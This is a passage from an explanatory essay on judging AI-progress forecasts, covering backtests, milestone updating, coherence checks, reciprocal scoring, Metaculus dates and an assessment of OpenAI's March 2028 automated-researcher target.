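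The table also contains far fewer independent outcomes than it appears to. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both included MATH and MMLU, and the AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* both covered OpenAI's revenue. A few companies produced nearly all of the record scores, and the same improvement often raised scores on several tests. The test results may reflect only two or three separate surprises, including the rapid progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 and the rise of models trained to reason step by step in late 2024.

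Whether forecasts are too high or too low also depends on who makes them. The largest underestimates came from general forecasters and broad panels of experts. The people who overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, in the survey and in *AI 2027*, already expected AI to advance very quickly. A survey's results could therefore seem to confirm or contradict the pattern depending on who took part.

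Slow adoption may have little to do with AI in particular. Participants in the 2022 tournament also overestimated the progress of climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes. Like driverless cars, these technologies need physical equipment, investment and customers, so forecasters have to predict more than progress in the laboratory.

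### How the dates on Metaculus have moved

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive can't be checked against an outcome yet, but Metaculus has a public record of how its users' forecasts have changed. In early 2022, their median date for "weakly general AI" was in the early 2040s. It fell to about 2028 that spring after a series of impressive new models, and became earlier still after GPT-4. By July 2026, it had returned to 2028, at August of that year. The median for the "first general AI system" was roughly 50 years away in 2020 and had fallen to about 2031 by the start of 2025. Over the following year it moved later, to about 2033, and in July 2026 it was October 2032.

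If forecasters have used all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise their forecast next. A long movement in one direction, such as the fall between 2020 and 2025, suggests that the early forecasts overlooked foreseeable progress, although a series of real surprises would look the same. The smaller changes since then have gone both ways, as changes to good forecasts should.

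The forecast for weakly general AI also differs from the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, because its date hasn't simply moved back as time passed. The date was about the same in 2026 as in the spring of 2022, so the remaining time shrank from six years to two, though the forecast could still be wrong.

### Does accuracy on short questions carry over to long ones?

The available data can't show whether people who predict next year's AI test scores well can also be trusted to forecast general AI, because the long-range questions have not been settled. Researchers have only been able to compare people's accuracy on short-range questions with their opinions about the distant future.

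In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of various long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the AI tests, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059 (higher is better). Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so a gap this small could easily have come from chance.

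These results arise partly because people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil expects general AI to take decades, and a crucial part of their disagreement is how closely test scores track progress towards it. Both could therefore make the same accurate forecasts for several years, but this would not tell us which of them was right about when general AI will arrive.

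More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which will let researchers compare accuracy over two or three years with accuracy over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has not, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, which would hardly distinguish the two groups. If he has, both groups will score badly, at 0.98 and 0.83 respectively.

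## How can a forecast be judged before its date arrives?

People often have to act on a forecast long before anyone can score it, but they can still test it in five ways: run its method on past data, check milestones that fall due sooner, compare it with the forecaster's other probabilities, change its assumptions, and ask forecasters to predict one another's answers. A forecast can pass all five tests and still be wrong, so the tests are better for finding weak forecasts than for confirming good ones.

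### Backtests

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six ways to predict the best score that AI will reach on a test. Two predicted the score directly, one from training compute and the other from release date. The other four first predicted one of two general measures of ability, then converted it into a score. The first measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The second was PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results on many tests.

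With release date and Elo, the two steps are:

Elo = *a* × date + *b*

Score = 1/(1 + e^(−(*g* × Elo + *h*)))

The researchers estimated *a* and *b* from record-setting models only, but *g* and *h* from all models. Substituting the first equation into the second gives an S-shaped curve over time. The direct method uses the same type of curve, so any gain in accuracy must come from the additional data.

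The backtest sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in percentage points.

| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
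| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The real forecasts, for January 2026, used release date and Elo because almost every leading model had an Elo rating. Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the participants' median forecasts.

| Test | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest survey | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
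| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula did about as well as the survey on two tests and much worse on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had expected AI to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, about a year later than it did. Their 95% interval, August 2025 to May 2033, contained the actual date, but an interval nearly eight years wide could easily do so even if the forecast was poor. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because the forecasts did not account for new models that reason for longer before answering.

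Their backtest could not have revealed this problem. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, whereas the real forecasts were made almost a year ahead. It used exam-style questions, while the real forecasts were about agents that write code and run experiments. They also used the backtest to help choose the method, so the method's errors in the backtest probably look too small, as with RAND's equation.

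*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a way to test AI forecasters on past questions by letting them search only material published before the date of each question. The test works only if a model's training data also ends before that date, since otherwise the data may contain the answer. People can't be tested this way because they can't forget the outcomes. With search, the best AI forecasters matched the consensus of prediction markets.

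### Milestones and short track records

A milestone is informative if it is much more likely when the distant forecast is going to come true than when it isn't. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AI will run whole research projects by 2030. They also think AI has an 80% chance of completing a week-long project by the end of 2027 if the 2030 forecast is right, and a 30% chance if it is wrong. If AI does complete one, the probability for 2030 becomes:

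(0.4 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 64%

If AI fails, the probability falls to 16%. But if the two chances were 80% and 70%, success would raise the probability to only 43%, and failure would lower it to 31%. Many test scores are probably milestones this weak, as in the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil. Forecasters should state both chances in advance, because a missed milestone is easy to explain away afterwards.

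Milestones also give forecasters a track record, but a short record says little about calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent events a 70% chance each. The chance that exactly *k* of them happen is:

C(10, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(10−*k*)

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* events out of ten. The chances of six, seven and eight events are 20%, 27% and 23%, or 70% in total, so the forecaster will get a result outside this range three times in ten by chance alone.

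An overconfident forecaster can easily look well calibrated, too. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each when the real chance is 60%, six to eight of them will happen 59% of the time. If the real chance is 50%, this will happen 37% of the time. With ten forecasts, the standard error of the success rate is about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes 100 forecasts, or more if the outcomes are related, as they often are in AI.

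### Coherence

Related probabilities must be consistent. An event can't be more likely by 2030 than by 2035, and reaching a harder target can't be more likely than reaching an easier one that it includes. In the milestone example, the chance of completing a week-long project is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50%. The forecaster is therefore equally likely to move to 64% or 16%, depending on whether the project is completed, and these average to the original 40%. Someone who says 40% now but would move to 64% or 30% has made a mistake, because those average to 47%.

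We can check whether a forecast is coherent before the outcome is known, but this can't show that the forecast is accurate. For example, someone who gives general AI no chance of arriving this century can be coherent and still be wrong.

It can also mislead when applied to a group's median answers. Suppose three people each estimate the chance that a company builds an AI researcher and the chance that this leads to general AI within a year.

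| Forecaster | AI researcher | General AI, if so | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| **Median** | **50%** | **50%** | **9%** |

Each person's answers are coherent, but the medians are not, since 50% of 50% is 25%. A survey's medians alone therefore can't show that any respondent reasoned badly.

### Which assumption moves the date?

Sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the date. Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, one assuming that developers would put a lot of work into the tools and prompts around a model, and the other assuming a simple setup. The setup makes a large difference, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one.

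With the better setup, the forecast date for a score of 90% was around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. With the simple setup, it was January 2028. The second date is outside the first interval because that interval covers uncertainty about the data but assumes the better setup.

A forecaster can test only the assumptions they have noticed, and changing them one at a time misses effects that appear only when two change together. A forecast date that barely moves when the assumptions change isn't always reassuring, as titotal's criticism of the *AI 2027* model showed.

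### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Some questions take so long to resolve that paying forecasters for accuracy wouldn't motivate them. In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring instead. Organisers put skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. If the other group is skilled and trying to be accurate, a person's best guess at its answer should be close to their best guess at the truth. When the researchers tested the method on questions that did resolve, the forecasts were about as accurate as those of people paid by the results.

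However, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching another group's forecast, so it can't correct an error that both groups share. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and AI reached it by then. Someone scored against that group would have had a perfect score for saying 2.3%. Someone who said 50% would have had a penalty of (0.5 − 0.023)², or about 0.23, although their forecast was much closer to the outcome. A person with unusual knowledge therefore has a reason to hide it if they think the other group lacks it.

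### What a dated AI forecast should report

Outsiders can run these tests only if forecasters publish enough detail. After finding how few AI systems had both compute and time horizon measurements, Costa proposed that every dated forecast report at least six things:

1. **The target:** what has to happen, for which systems, and exactly what quantity the forecast estimates.
2. **The test:** its name and version, how its questions have changed, and how the forecaster put scores from different versions on one scale.
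3. **The setup:** the exact model, harness and tools, who or what judged the answers, and how much computing the model could use.
4. **The overlap in the data:** which systems have measurements of both the input and the result, and how the forecaster handled those that don't.
5. **The sources:** where the data came from, how far the sources depend on one another, and whether anyone has independently repeated the measurements.
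6. **The backtest:** a procedure fixed in advance, with a scoring rule, that still applies after a test changes.

Pimpale and colleagues meet much of this standard. They described their own setup in detail and ran a backtest. They used release date instead of compute because developers no longer published compute figures for most leading models. But their RE-Bench scores came from METR, and they did not know the details of METR's setup. That makes it harder to tell whether their largest error came from the trend or the measurements.

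Costa wrote the list for forecasts that extrapolate from measurements. Many of the best-known forecast dates in AI come from company announcements, which usually report much less.

### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI aims to create an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This target is not a neutral forecast, because OpenAI can move staff and computers to meet it, has commercial reasons to sound confident, and will probably be the first to judge whether it has succeeded.

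OpenAI's goal has been described in different ways. The Information reported that in October 2025 chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI able to do more advanced research by March 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean AI that could handle entire research projects alone. By June 2026, according to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), OpenAI expected that AI might be doing a considerable part of its research alongside its staff. In September, OpenAI described a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. A system could fit the last two descriptions without fitting Harvey's, though part of the difference may come from journalists' paraphrases.

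OpenAI also announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Between January and July, more than half of the successful tasks of that length needed at least one human intervention. The definition is loose enough that these figures don't contradict the announcement.

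These rough ratings apply the six properties to the 2028 target.

| Property | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test of success | Partly | OpenAI describes the system but gives no pass mark or outside judge |
| Breakdown into parts | Yes | It divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating |
| Known relation from inputs to results | No | No formula connects compute or spending to research ability |
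| Measure of distance remaining | Partly | It publishes success rates by length and kind of task, but no level that would be enough |
| List of unknowns, with experiments | Partly | It names bottlenecks such as compute, but no tests that would settle how much they matter |
| Data from earlier cases | No | Nobody has built an automated researcher |

Much of the published data describes activity rather than research ability. For example, the median researcher's agents used over $600 of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Success rates are more useful, but OpenAI estimated them with an AI classifier and left out cases with unclear outcomes. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Pachocki has proposed comparing companies' models by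 pretraining loss. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though almost three years separate them.

OpenAI has not published a formula for the date, so we cannot backtest it. We can still test how sensitive the date is by extending the company's own success rates. These rates imply a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling every five months. The table also shows a projection using the fastest rate in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 results, a doubling every 89 days.

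| Task that agents complete unaided half the time | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Three working days (24 hours) | March 2028 | August 2027 |
| One working month (167 hours) | May 2029 | April 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | November 2030 | March 2029 |

The target date is plausible if an automated researcher only needs to complete three-day tasks, but it looks early if the researcher must handle a year-long project. The date depends more on how "researcher" is defined than on the doubling time. Extending either trend also means assuming that faster coding will keep speeding up research. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that researchers would still have to wait for computers to test their ideas.

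A simpler extrapolation fails a coherence check when extended to March 2028. If the log odds of success keep rising at the rate seen from March to October, agents will complete about 74% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 70% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by June 2027. By March 2028, they will complete 91.6% and 92.4%, which would make the longer tasks slightly easier than the shorter ones. At least one of the trends will presumably have changed by then, so the mid-2027 figures are more useful as a milestone.

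The other milestones in the next table start from the state of OpenAI's research in autumn 2026. Agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models, and 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing. Staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly more than Epoch's estimate of 14.

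| Evidence by mid-2027 | Would count for the target | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks, same mix as in 2026 | At least 70% success without help | Less than 50% |
| Tasks of several days | Frequent success without help | Success only with repeated help |
| Weakest kinds of work | Success rates close to the average | Still around 25–30% |
| Key ideas behind new models | Several teams credit AI with some of them | People still supply nearly all of them |
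| Growth in the capabilities index | Well above 16 points a year | Still 14 to 16 points |

These thresholds are judgments too, but fixing them now makes it harder to reinterpret the results later. Higher spending on agents should not count as evidence for or against the forecast. The evidence would be much stronger if outside evaluators repeated the measurements on a fixed set of tasks. Reciprocal scoring could produce an outside probability for March 2028, but both groups of forecasters would first need the same definition of an automated researcher.

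Newer statements have not made the target easier to check. In its November report, OpenAI wrote that people were still central to its research, and that its reporting did not signal an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives the development of its successors. At a conference soon afterwards, chief executive Sam Altman predicted that progress would accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He gave no measure for testing that prediction.

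OpenAI may also miss the date on purpose. It paused some training in the summer of 2026 for safety reasons and says it will slow or stop again if it can't make a system safe enough. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself hopes for a slowdown. If OpenAI published how long each pause lasted and which work it stopped, outsiders could tell a deliberate delay from a technical one. The record of the 1976 fusion plan doesn't allow them to make that distinction.
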